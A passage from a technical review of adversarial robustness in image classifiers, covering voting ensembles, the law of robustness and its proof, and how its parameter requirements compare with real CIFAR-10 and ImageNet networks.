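The bagging theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest another change of procedure, letting several adversarially trained networks vote. No test of this on images seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which used bagging and boosting to combine adversarially trained decision-tree models that detect intrusions in computer networks. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the combination, compared with 25% for adversarially trained models and 56% for undefended models.

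This is weak evidence for the effect of voting. The combination used only the type of model that had proved most robust after adversarial training, so some of its advantage may come from that choice. The attacks were also transferred from other models, and an attacker who targets the vote directly could do better.

### Separating a failure of method from a limit

A failure is one of method if it disappears when the training procedure changes but the data, model size and computing power stay fixed. Early stopping more than meets this condition, because it uses the same network, less computation, and slightly fewer training images if some are withheld.

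Most other improvements also change the data, model size or computation. The unlabelled images add data, and wider networks add parameters. A robust teacher may pass on what a larger network learned from more images, and training the teacher takes computation. Self-distillation makes the comparison fairer because the teacher is an earlier copy of the same network. Lee and Chung found that a copy from the point in training when the network was most robust reduces overfitting, while one from the end of training makes it worse. This still requires a second training run.

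A vote among ten networks uses ten times as many parameters as a single network and takes about ten times as long to train. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be a form of overparameterization. A fair test of voting would therefore compare it with a single network of the same total size and training time.

If a new procedure succeeds with the same resources, the old procedure caused the earlier failure. But the failure of every known procedure doesn't prove that the resources are insufficient, because a better procedure may still exist. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers all procedures, like the lower bound on samples in the Gaussian model.

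## The law of robustness and its proof, 2020–2026

For model size, theorists have proved a limit that holds for all training procedures. This limit, the law of robustness, is a lower bound on the number of parameters that a smooth function needs to fit noisy data. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures smoothness. If a function outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at a training point, an attacker has to move the point by at least $1/L$ to reverse the sign, so a small $L$ guarantees robustness at the training points.

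### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from a coin toss. Such data contain no pattern to learn, so a network can only memorize them. They conjectured that, with high probability, every network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

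$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

that fits all the labels satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\sqrt{\frac nm}$$

for some constant $C>0$, as long as the activation function $\psi$ is itself Lipschitz.

Earlier work had shown that about $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorize the labels. The conjecture implies that a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d$, and that a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, requires about $n$ neurons, or $d$ times as many.

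With $n$ neurons, a smooth fit is easy to construct. For each training point $x_i$, take one ReLU neuron that computes

$$10\,y_i\max(0,\;x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

Each neuron outputs $y_i$ at its training point $x_i$ and is active only in a small cap around that point. In high dimension the caps do not overlap and each contains a single training point, so the sum of the neurons fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The robust network in Vardi and colleagues' example works the same way.

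Small networks have to be steep because a network with $m$ neurons responds only to the input's components in $m$ directions. Two random points with opposite labels are about $\sqrt2$ apart, but for most pairs only a fraction of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of that distance lies in those directions. The output has to change by 2 over this short distance, so $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. Bubeck and colleagues made this argument rigorous for $n\ge d$, which proves the conjecture when $n$ is close to $d$. For much larger $n$ the conjectured bound is stronger, and they proved it only in special cases, such as certain networks with polynomial activations.

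They also trained networks on 10,000 random points in 10 to 5,000 dimensions and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 other random points. With $n$ neurons, this slope stayed roughly constant as the dimension increased. With $10n/d$ neurons, it grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, as the conjecture predicts. A random sample can miss the steepest places, so these slopes only approximate the Lipschitz constant.

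### The general theorem

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of this kind for almost any type of model, including deep networks. The data are $n$ independent examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between $-1$ and $1$. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Bounded parameters.** The functions in the class have $p$ real parameters. The parameter vectors lie in a set of diameter at most $W$, and moving them by a distance $s$ changes the output at any input by at most $Js$.
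- **Isoperimetric inputs.** The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant $c$, or come from a mixture of distributions that each do.
- **Label noise.** Let $g(x)$ be the average label at input $x$. The labels vary around $g(x)$ with an average variance of $\sigma^2>0$, the noise level.
- **Fit below the noise level.** The function has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\eta$ on the training data, for some $\eta>0$.

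With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class that meets the last condition then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,\big[\,p\log(1+60WJ/\eta)+\log(4/\delta)\,\big]}}$$

for a universal constant $C>0$. Apart from constants and logarithms, this is $\sqrt{nd/p}$. A fit with a constant $L$ therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas a fit of any kind typically needs only about $n$. A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, which gives the conjectured $\sqrt{n/m}$ for networks with bounded weights. A weight that a convolutional network uses in many places counts only once.

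The noise condition is essential. If every label were $+1$, a constant function with a single parameter would fit perfectly with $L=0$. For a more complicated task without noise, a small class might contain the true rule and so also fit perfectly. With noisy labels, even the best predictor, $g$, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, so a function whose training error is clearly lower has matched part of the noise.

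A training procedure can therefore avoid the law by stopping when its training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke regard Rice and colleagues' early-stopping experiments as support for this. However, most of the robust error on CIFAR-10 remained after early stopping, which suggests that memorized noise is only part of the problem.

Under isoperimetry, smooth functions are nearly constant, typically varying by order $L/\sqrt d$, so they can't easily fit random labels. Allowing mixtures makes the condition more realistic, since images may fall into separate clusters. A function can take a different value on each cluster, but it still has to fit the noisy labels within each one. The number of clusters must be small compared with $n\eta^2$, because if every example came from its own cluster, at a location known in advance, a function could memorize the labels with one parameter per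 cluster and no steep slopes.

If a function class has too few parameters, none of its functions can fit the data below the noise level, so the law holds trivially. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of this with explicit constants, in which $p$ must exceed about $n\eta^2/1024$, up to a logarithmic factor, for such a fit to be possible. The law is therefore informative for models with between roughly $n\eta^2$ and $nd$ parameters.

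### The proof

The simplest case is an exact fit to random labels, with $n/2$ of each sign. Take a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone draws the data, and suppose that its average value is at least 0. At each point with label $-1$, the function must be at least 1 below its average. By isoperimetry, the probability of this is at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. There are $n/2$ such points and they are independent, so

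$$\Pr[f\text{ fits}]\ \le\ \Big(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\Big)^{n/2}\ \approx\ e^{-nd/(4cL^2)} .$$

If the average is negative, the same argument applies to the points with label $+1$. The approximation ignores the factor of 2, which matters little when $d$ is much larger than $cL^2$.

A training algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data, so the bound must cover every function it might choose. For a class of $N$ functions with Lipschitz constants of at most $L$, the union bound gives

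$$\Pr[\text{some function fits}]\ \le\ \exp\!\Big(\ln N-\frac{nd}{4cL^2}\Big).$$

This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/(4c\ln N)}$.

A network with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, but nearly equal parameters give nearly equal functions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore choose a finite set of parameter vectors, dense enough that every function in the class is within $\eta/8$ of a selected one at every input. The set needs at most $(1+60WJ/\eta)^p$ vectors, so $\ln N$ is at most $p\ln(1+60WJ/\eta)$. Replacing a function with a selected neighbour could raise its Lipschitz constant above $L$, so they select only parameter vectors whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$.

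For an approximate fit, let $z_i=y_i-g(x_i)$ be the noise in the $i$th label. Expanding the squared error and dropping the nonnegative term $(g-f)^2$ gives

$$\sigma^2-\eta\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,g(x_i)-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,f(x_i).$$

With enough data, the first term on the right is close to $\sigma^2$ and the second is close to 0. The function must therefore correlate with the noise, with

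$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac\eta4 .$$

Now split $f(x_i)$ into its average and a fluctuation. The average contributes little, because the noise itself averages out to nearly zero. The fluctuations are of order $L\sqrt{c/d}$, and the probability that they contribute $\eta/8$ or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta^2nd}{10^4\,cL^2}\Big).$$

This has the same form as in the exact case, so the union bound and the finite set of parameters complete the proof. The small chance that the noise behaves unusually depends only on the labels, so the union bound doesn't multiply it by $N$.

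The same calculation gives a generalization bound. When $p$ is much smaller than $nd/L^2$, every $L$-Lipschitz function in the class has nearly the same loss on the training data as on new data. No function can have a loss below the noise level on new data, so none of these functions can have a loss much below it on the training data. The generalization bound also covers losses other than the squared error.

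### A construction that nearly matches the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about $nd$ parameters are enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so one can place a bump around each training point and give it the height of that point's label:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\max\big(0,\;1-2\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

The bumps have a radius of $\tfrac12$ and do not overlap. The function fits every label exactly, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Its $n(d+1)$ parameters are the $d$ coordinates and the label of each point.

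A model with fewer parameters can store locations less precisely by first projecting every input onto a fixed subspace of $p/n$ dimensions. Storing the projected points takes about $p$ parameters, but the projection shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. The bumps must be narrower by the same factor, which raises the Lipschitz constant to order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. This works as long as the subspace has at least on the order of $\log n$ dimensions, so the construction matches the lower bound over almost its whole range, up to logarithmic factors.

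### An example with 1,000 points

Take $n=1{,}000$ random points in $d=100$ dimensions. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives the following values:

| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Largest radius that such an $L$ guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Typical points are about 1.4 apart. The smaller model has one parameter per label, but its Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness only to changes of about 7% of that distance. The larger model has one parameter for each of the 100,000 coordinates in the data.

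The table shows only how the bound scales. Any function that fits these labels has $L>1$, because its output must change by 2 between points less than 2 apart. The bump construction has $L=2$ with 101,000 parameters.

The simple version of the proof gives a numerical bound if each parameter takes one of 256 values. A model with 1,000 parameters can then represent at most $2^{8000}$ functions. For $c=1$, $L=2$ and 500 labels of each sign, the probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant at most 2 fits the data is at most $(2e^{-12.5})^{500}$, or about $e^{-5903}$. Multiplying by $2^{8000}$, which is about $e^{5545}$, gives a bound of about $e^{-358}$ for all these functions together. Any such model that fits the data therefore almost certainly has a Lipschitz constant above 2.

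That is barely more than any function needs to fit the data, because the closest points with opposite labels are only slightly more than 1 apart. In 10,000 dimensions, however, the same calculation shows that the Lipschitz constant must exceed 20, while the distances between the points alone would allow about 1.5.

The general theorem needs much more data. Peter's explicit version requires more than 11,000 examples even in the most favourable case, and its lower bound is then less than a thousandth of $\sqrt{nd/p}$. These constants are not optimized.

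### Why the weights must be bounded

The union bound depends on how many different functions the parameters can encode. Parameters of polynomial size add only a logarithmic factor, but a single real parameter of unlimited size can encode any amount of information. For example, it could select one function from a huge list of smooth functions.

Bubeck and Sellke turned this idea into a three-layer network. The signs of the $d$ coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ regions, and there are $2^{2^d}$ ways to assign a label to each region. Their network has one adjustable parameter, of size up to $2^{2^d}$, which selects one of these assignments. If there are at most $2^d/100$ random points, most points are alone in their region, and with high probability some value of the parameter labels at least three quarters of the points correctly.

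The network's Lipschitz constant is only of order $d^{3/2}$. For $d=40$, that is about 250, and the network can fit about 11 billion points. With $p=1$, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd}$, or about 660,000. The network needs an unusual activation function that nobody has written down explicitly. Bubeck and Sellke left open whether ReLU networks with unbounded weights can violate the law in the same way.

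The law still applies when a large network is compressed. If at most $s$ of a network's $p$ weights are nonzero, the theorem holds with about $s\log p$ in place of $p$. Training a large network and distilling it into a small one can therefore gain at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the original.

For ordinary deep networks, the bound weakens somewhat with depth. With $D$ layers and weights at most polynomial in size, it is about $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. The factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms also stays polynomial, and the bound then gives little reason to use parameters for depth rather than width.

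### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke did not settle the original conjecture, which places no limit on the weights. In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithm for all continuous piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU. For random inputs on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian inputs of sufficiently high dimension, any such network that fits the data by $\eta$ below the noise level satisfies

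$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C'mnd/\eta)}} ,$$

where the constants depend only on the number of linear pieces in the activation.

A finite set of weights cannot approximate all such networks, since the weights may be arbitrarily large. Two neurons with weights of a million and minus a million can even cancel each other and leave a smooth function. Shmalo therefore counts the functions themselves. Every two-layer ReLU network can be written as

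$$f(x)=v\cdot x+b+\sum_j \alpha_j\max(0,\;u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1. Each term has a kink along the hyperplane $u_j\cdot x=t_j$, on which the neuron switches on. Terms with the same hyperplane are merged, so neurons that cancel exactly disappear.

Now choose a point on the $j$th hyperplane that lies on none of the others, and cross the hyperplane there at a right angle. Only the $j$th neuron switches on, so the slope changes by exactly $\alpha_j$. The slope of an $L$-Lipschitz function always lies between $-L$ and $L$, and therefore

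$$|\alpha_j|\ \le\ 2L .$$

Two neurons on slightly different hyperplanes can still have large opposite weights, but the function is then very steep in the narrow gap between them. (On a sphere the bound has an extra factor that depends on the position of the kink.)

A limit on the kinks also limits $v$ and $b$, so about $md$ bounded numbers describe every $L$-Lipschitz function that the network can represent. To within an accuracy of $\eta$, the logarithm of the number of distinct functions is at most of order

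$$md\,\log\!\Big(\frac{md\,(2+L)}{\eta}\Big),$$

whatever the original weights were. The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. It also shows that redundant neurons do not help, because what counts is the number of distinct kinks. A ReLU network with a million neurons but only 100 distinct kinks obeys essentially the same bound as one with 100 neurons.

This argument does not work for smooth activations, which have no kinks. The function

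$$\frac{\psi(u\cdot x+h)-\psi(u\cdot x)}{h}$$

uses two neurons whose output weights grow without limit as $h$ shrinks, yet the function itself can remain smooth and bounded. Shmalo proved the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation when the network has a single neuron and there are enough data, and over certain ranges of dimension for networks with two or three. For wider networks with smooth activations and unlimited weights, it remains largely open. It is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary, and whether two-layer networks with far fewer than $n$ neurons can reach a Lipschitz constant as low as $\sqrt{n/m}$. At the other end of the range, Shmalo constructed a ReLU network with $2n$ neurons and a Lipschitz constant below 5.

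### Why size alone does not make a network robust

Under the law, having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. For example, adding neurons with zero weights to a fragile network raises its parameter count without changing its output.

Training need not find the smooth functions that a larger network can represent. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions until they fit the labels well below the noise level, with a penalty that favoured smooth functions:

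| Neurons | $\sqrt{n/m}$ | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

With 16 times as many neurons, the lower bound fell by 75% but the steepest slope fell by only 14%. The penalty was indirect and training stopped before the optimum, so smoother networks of these sizes may exist. Theoretical results also suggest that the type of model matters. As Peter recounts, Simone Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under their measure of sensitivity, models with random, untrained features remain fragile at every size, while certain models based on the neural tangent kernel become robust at about $nd$ parameters. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient descent leaves certain two-layer networks fragile at any width.

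The Lipschitz constant measures a network's steepest slope anywhere, so a large one does not prove that the network is fragile on most images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels with an average squared slope that is exponentially small. For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a related law that also accounts for how stable the predictions are, and again finds that on the order of $nd$ parameters are necessary.

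The law also relates smoothness to training error, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between training error, smoothness and robust test error as an open problem. The large robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 shows that a network can be large enough to fit its training set robustly and still fail on new images.

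## Whether the parameter requirement binds real networks, 2021–2026

According to the law of robustness, a model needs about $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Bubeck and Sellke compared this number with the parameter counts of real networks, in a discussion they called highly speculative. They started with MNIST, on which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of several sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, which is chance, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

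MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million parameters. They considered this far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example. Their range is more accurate for the later rise to 95%, but not for the jump, where the classical rule's 60,000 parameters is too low by a factor of about three and the low end of their range is too high by a factor of five.

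Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

### The choice of dimension

The prediction depends heavily on the dimension:

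| Dataset | Images | Dimension | Images × dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (every pixel) | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 1 million to 10 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 200,000 (every value) | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 700 to 7,000 (implied by the prediction) | 10 billion to 100 billion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (every value) | 154 million |

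For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values in an image. They also cited a published estimate of about 40. At that dimension, the requirement is 560 million parameters, a size already in use in 2021.

Isoperimetry depends on how widely the images spread as well as on their intrinsic dimension, so an estimate of 40 is not enough on its own. A $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r<1$ behaves as if its dimension were $d/r^2$. If ImageNet consisted of 40-dimensional clusters with a radius of 0.24, the dimension to use would be about 700, and with a radius of 0.08 it would be above 6,000. Bubeck and Sellke do not measure such radii. Their proof of the law for the intrinsic dimension also requires the images to lie on a surface that curves like a sphere.

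### How smooth a robust network must be

These estimates assume a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but the attacks on photographs are small enough that a steeper function would still resist them. For a general $L$, the requirement is about $nd/L^2$ parameters.

On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values in photographs typically differ from their average by about 0.25. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031 is about an eighth of that. If the images are centred and rescaled to length 1, the attack therefore has a Euclidean length of at most about 1/8. A function with $L=8$ that outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at the training images withstands such attacks on those images. Raising $L$ from 1 to 8 divides the requirement by 64, from 154 million parameters to 2.4 million. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 is half as large and allows $L=16$, which lowers the requirement from 10–100 billion parameters to about 40–400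 million. The MNIST experiments used a radius of 0.3, about as large as the typical variation of a pixel, so $L$ must be about 1 there.

Accounting for label noise lowers the requirement further. One form of the law contains the factor $\eta^2/\sigma^2$, where $\eta$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level $\sigma^2$. Since $\eta$ cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, the factor is at most $\sigma^2$. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate the noise with the ordinary error of good models, a couple of percent on MNIST. If 2% of $\pm1$ labels are wrong, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.08, and the requirement falls by a factor of at least 12. The law also contains an unknown constant, so agreement with experiments to within a factor of ten is weak evidence for it.

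### CIFAR-10 networks

If the requirement is simply $nd$, about 154 million parameters, the largest CIFAR-10 networks already meet it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 316 million parameters for their main comparison. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters, about half of $nd$, reached 71.6%. Their best result, 73.7%, came from a network larger than any in that comparison.

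However, these networks trained mostly on generated images, up to hundreds of millions. If $n$ includes those images, $nd$ exceeds a trillion and every network is far too small. The right count depends on what the network memorizes. A network trained on each image only once or a few times has little opportunity to memorize the labels, so the law may not apply to it, as with a network whose training stops at the noise level.

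### A billion parameters on ImageNet

The largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifier seems to be the vision transformer (ViT) that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. A ViT divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. To reduce computation, the team trained it mostly on small images with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Most of the images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

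| Network | Parameters | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 1.28 million | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 1.28 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 304 million | 1.3 billion | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 1.3 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first two networks come from earlier work by others. The parameter count for ViT-H/14 is from Wang and colleagues, but the standard design has about 630 million parameters. The largest network beat the previous record by 11.4 points, using about 12 times as much computation.

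Wang and colleagues also varied size and data separately, and larger networks helped mainly when there was enough data. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack. On the 1.28 million images of the 1,000-class ImageNet, it was 52.5% for ViT-B, 54.7% for ViT-L and only 54.9% for the much larger ViT-H. With the 13 million images of the full dataset and longer training, ViT-L reached 58.3% and ViT-H reached 60.5%. ViT-L reached 62.2% after training on 400 million web images. Replacing the small dataset with the full one added 1.4 points even when the number of training steps stayed the same.

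These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction for ImageNet. No network has reached 10 billion parameters, and 71% robust accuracy is well short of ordinary accuracy. But robust accuracy rose by more than 11 points in networks no more than a tenth of the predicted minimum size. The training set was also about 90 times as large as the one used for the prediction, which should have raised the requirement. ViT-g has less than one parameter per training image and saw each web image about four times, so it probably did not memorize many noisy labels.

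Few researchers work at this scale. The four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) have at most about 200 million parameters.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

It is unknown whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and required only that the data lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ may then vary by order $L$ instead of $L/\sqrt d$, because the only limit on its variation is that no two inputs are more than 2 apart. The rest of the proof is nearly unchanged, but the factor $d$ disappears from the bound. Bubeck and Sellke mention an intermediate case where the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of smooth functions but allows large deviations more often than isoperimetry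 does.

| Assumption | Lower bound on $L$, without constants | CIFAR-10 parameters for $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | 154 million |
| Poincaré inequality | $n\sqrt d/p$ | 2.8 million |
| Bounded data only | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | 50,000 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough, pointing out that models with about 1 million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and models with 10 million to 100 million can fit ImageNet. Their theorem only gives a weaker lower bound, so it does not prove that about $n$ parameters suffice. The stronger bound still holds for data that satisfy isoperimetry. About $n$ parameters are enough in extreme cases, such as the earlier one with a separate cluster for every example. Their examples of real networks are also consistent with the original law once the law is adjusted for the small attack radius.

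Their bound holds for every $\ell_p$ norm, including the per-pixel norm that most experiments use. Bubeck and Sellke proved their own bound for Euclidean distance and only expect a per-pixel version to hold.

Wu and colleagues also proved that $L$ must be at least of order $\eta\,n^{1/d}$, however many parameters the model has. With enough points in a fixed space, some lie close together and have conflicting noisy labels, so any function that fits them is steep. They suggest that with very large datasets it may help to discard data or add artificial dimensions. Real datasets are far from that size. The value of $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, and only 1.7 even for 1.3 billion images with an effective dimension of 40. Wang and colleagues also found that robust accuracy rose as they added data.

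### Models of the same size can differ

The contrast between random-feature models and models based on the neural tangent kernel shows that size is not everything. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, fitted both to the training data without an attacker and measured sensitivity at a new input $z$ as

$$\|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|,$$

which is roughly the change in output per unit of relative change in the input. A robust model keeps this number bounded as the dimension and the dataset grow.

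The random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. For many common activation functions, its sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, no matter how many neurons it has. This bound grows slowly (without constants, it is about 6 for 50,000 examples), and the proof requires $n$ to be well below $d^{3/2}$.

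The tangent-kernel model approximates a wide network by treating its output as linear in small changes to its starting weights. If the activation function is even, meaning that $\psi(-t)=\psi(t)$, the model's sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the law. This condition excludes the common ReLU activation.

The theorem on random features does not cover activations whose slope averages to zero, such as $t^2$. In experiments on Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, random-feature models were much less sensitive with $t^2$ than with the standard activation $\tanh t$. The choice of activation can therefore affect sensitivity as much as model size does.

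### A law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because dividing all of a network's scores by 100 also divides the constant by 100, without changing any prediction. In March 2026, *The Price of Robustness* replaced it with class stability $S(f)$, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this average is not determined by the single place where the network's scores change fastest.

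The main theorem concerns a finite set of $N$ classifiers on data that satisfy isoperimetry with constant $c$. Let $p=\ln N$ be at least $n$, and suppose that even the best classifier in the set has an error of at least $\eta$ on new data. With enough examples and some mild conditions on the classifiers, it is then very likely that every classifier whose training error is at least $\eta$ below that best error satisfies

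$$S(f)\ <\ \max\left\{\frac{C}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{2C}{\eta}}\right\}$$

for a universal constant $C$. In high dimension the second term is small, so a classifier that fits the noise and still has a constant average distance to the boundary needs $p$ of order $nd$. A network whose weights are 16-bit numbers belongs to a finite set, with $p$ about 11 times the number of weights, so the theorem can apply to networks as computers store them.

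For weights that vary continuously, the proof requires a different measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This measure is never larger than $S(f)$. It must be low for a small network that fits the noise, but the network's average distance could still be high.

The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Nearly all reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, the researchers attacked each image with increasing radii until the prediction changed, which can overestimate the true distance to the decision boundary. Stability rose with network width and followed test accuracy, whereas the usual measures based on weight size did not. Stability also rose with width in networks with step-function activations, which have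 no finite Lipschitz constant.

This is the direction the law suggests, but the experiments do not test the threshold. The widest fully connected CIFAR-10 network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, and stability was already levelling off. *The Price of Robustness* attributes the levelling off to the limited stability of even the best possible classifier. The fully connected networks classified only about 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they provide little evidence about the networks that hold robustness records.

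### From training error to robust test error

More and colleagues took up the open problem of how these laws relate to robust test error, starting from a short argument. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. If its training error is $\eta$ below the noise level, its robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\varepsilon)^2$. On new data no function has an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, so

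$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2 .$$

A smooth function that memorizes noise therefore does worse on new data than on its training data. The guaranteed gap between the two equals $\eta$ when there is no attacker and shrinks as the attack radius grows. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarially trained networks have a much larger gap under attack than without one.

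They also derive lower bounds on $L$ from this inequality. The general bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. The bound for functions with a small robust error depends on the radius and never exceeds order $1/\varepsilon$. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, and More and colleagues say that a bound that did would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments, so the link between network size and robust test error remains open.

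### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that low robust test error can require a far larger network. For some tasks, the network's size must be exponential in $d$, even when a linear classifier suffices without an attacker. Fitting the training set robustly takes comparatively few parameters. If different classes are well separated, a ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can do it for any labels, and at least order $\sqrt{nd}$ are necessary. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,000.

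Their construction places points on a grid in the first $d-1$ coordinates, with neighbours at least a distance $s$ apart. Each grid point has an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate encodes it as a value slightly above or below $\tfrac12$. A linear classifier can use that coordinate alone to classify every unperturbed point correctly. But an attacker can set it to exactly $\tfrac12$, so a robust classifier has to store the label of each grid point. These labels are a geometric version of the hidden table in the 2018 toy task.

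With $K$ positions along each axis, there are $K^{d-1}$ grid points and $2^{K^{d-1}}$ possible tables. Networks with $M$ parameters have a VC dimension at most polynomial in $M$, so they cannot represent most of the tables, even approximately, unless $M$ is exponential in $d$. For at least one table, every smaller network has a robust error of about 10% or more if all grid points are equally likely. The lower bound on $M$ is of order $s^{-(d-1)/6}$. For CIFAR-10's dimension and $s = 0.212$, the smallest distance between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, this is about $10^{345}$ parameters.

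Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy stems from this limit on what networks can represent, not from the training algorithms. The theorem is weak support for that. It requires every region of an enormous grid to have a substantial share of the probability, and labels with no pattern beyond the fragile coordinate. No learner could learn such labels from 50,000 examples either, so the task is hard as much for lack of data as for lack of network size. Current robust errors on CIFAR-10 are above 10%, so they do not contradict the theorem, but nothing indicates that the labels of photographs are as patternless as it requires. Photographs do have patterns, which is why networks can classify new ones.

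Li and colleagues also considered data on a $k$-dimensional surface within the $d$-dimensional space, with an attacker who must stay on the surface. Under some conditions on the surface, a network of size exponential in roughly $k\log d$ is then enough. The lower bound is of order

$$\left(s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2},$$

which grows with $k$ only if $s\sqrt{d/k}$ is below 1. With CIFAR-10's dimension and class distance, this requires $k$ to be above 138. If photographs have an effective dimension of about 40, as in the estimate for ImageNet, the bound is below 1 and places no restriction on the size of the network.

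## Generated images as training data, 2021–2024

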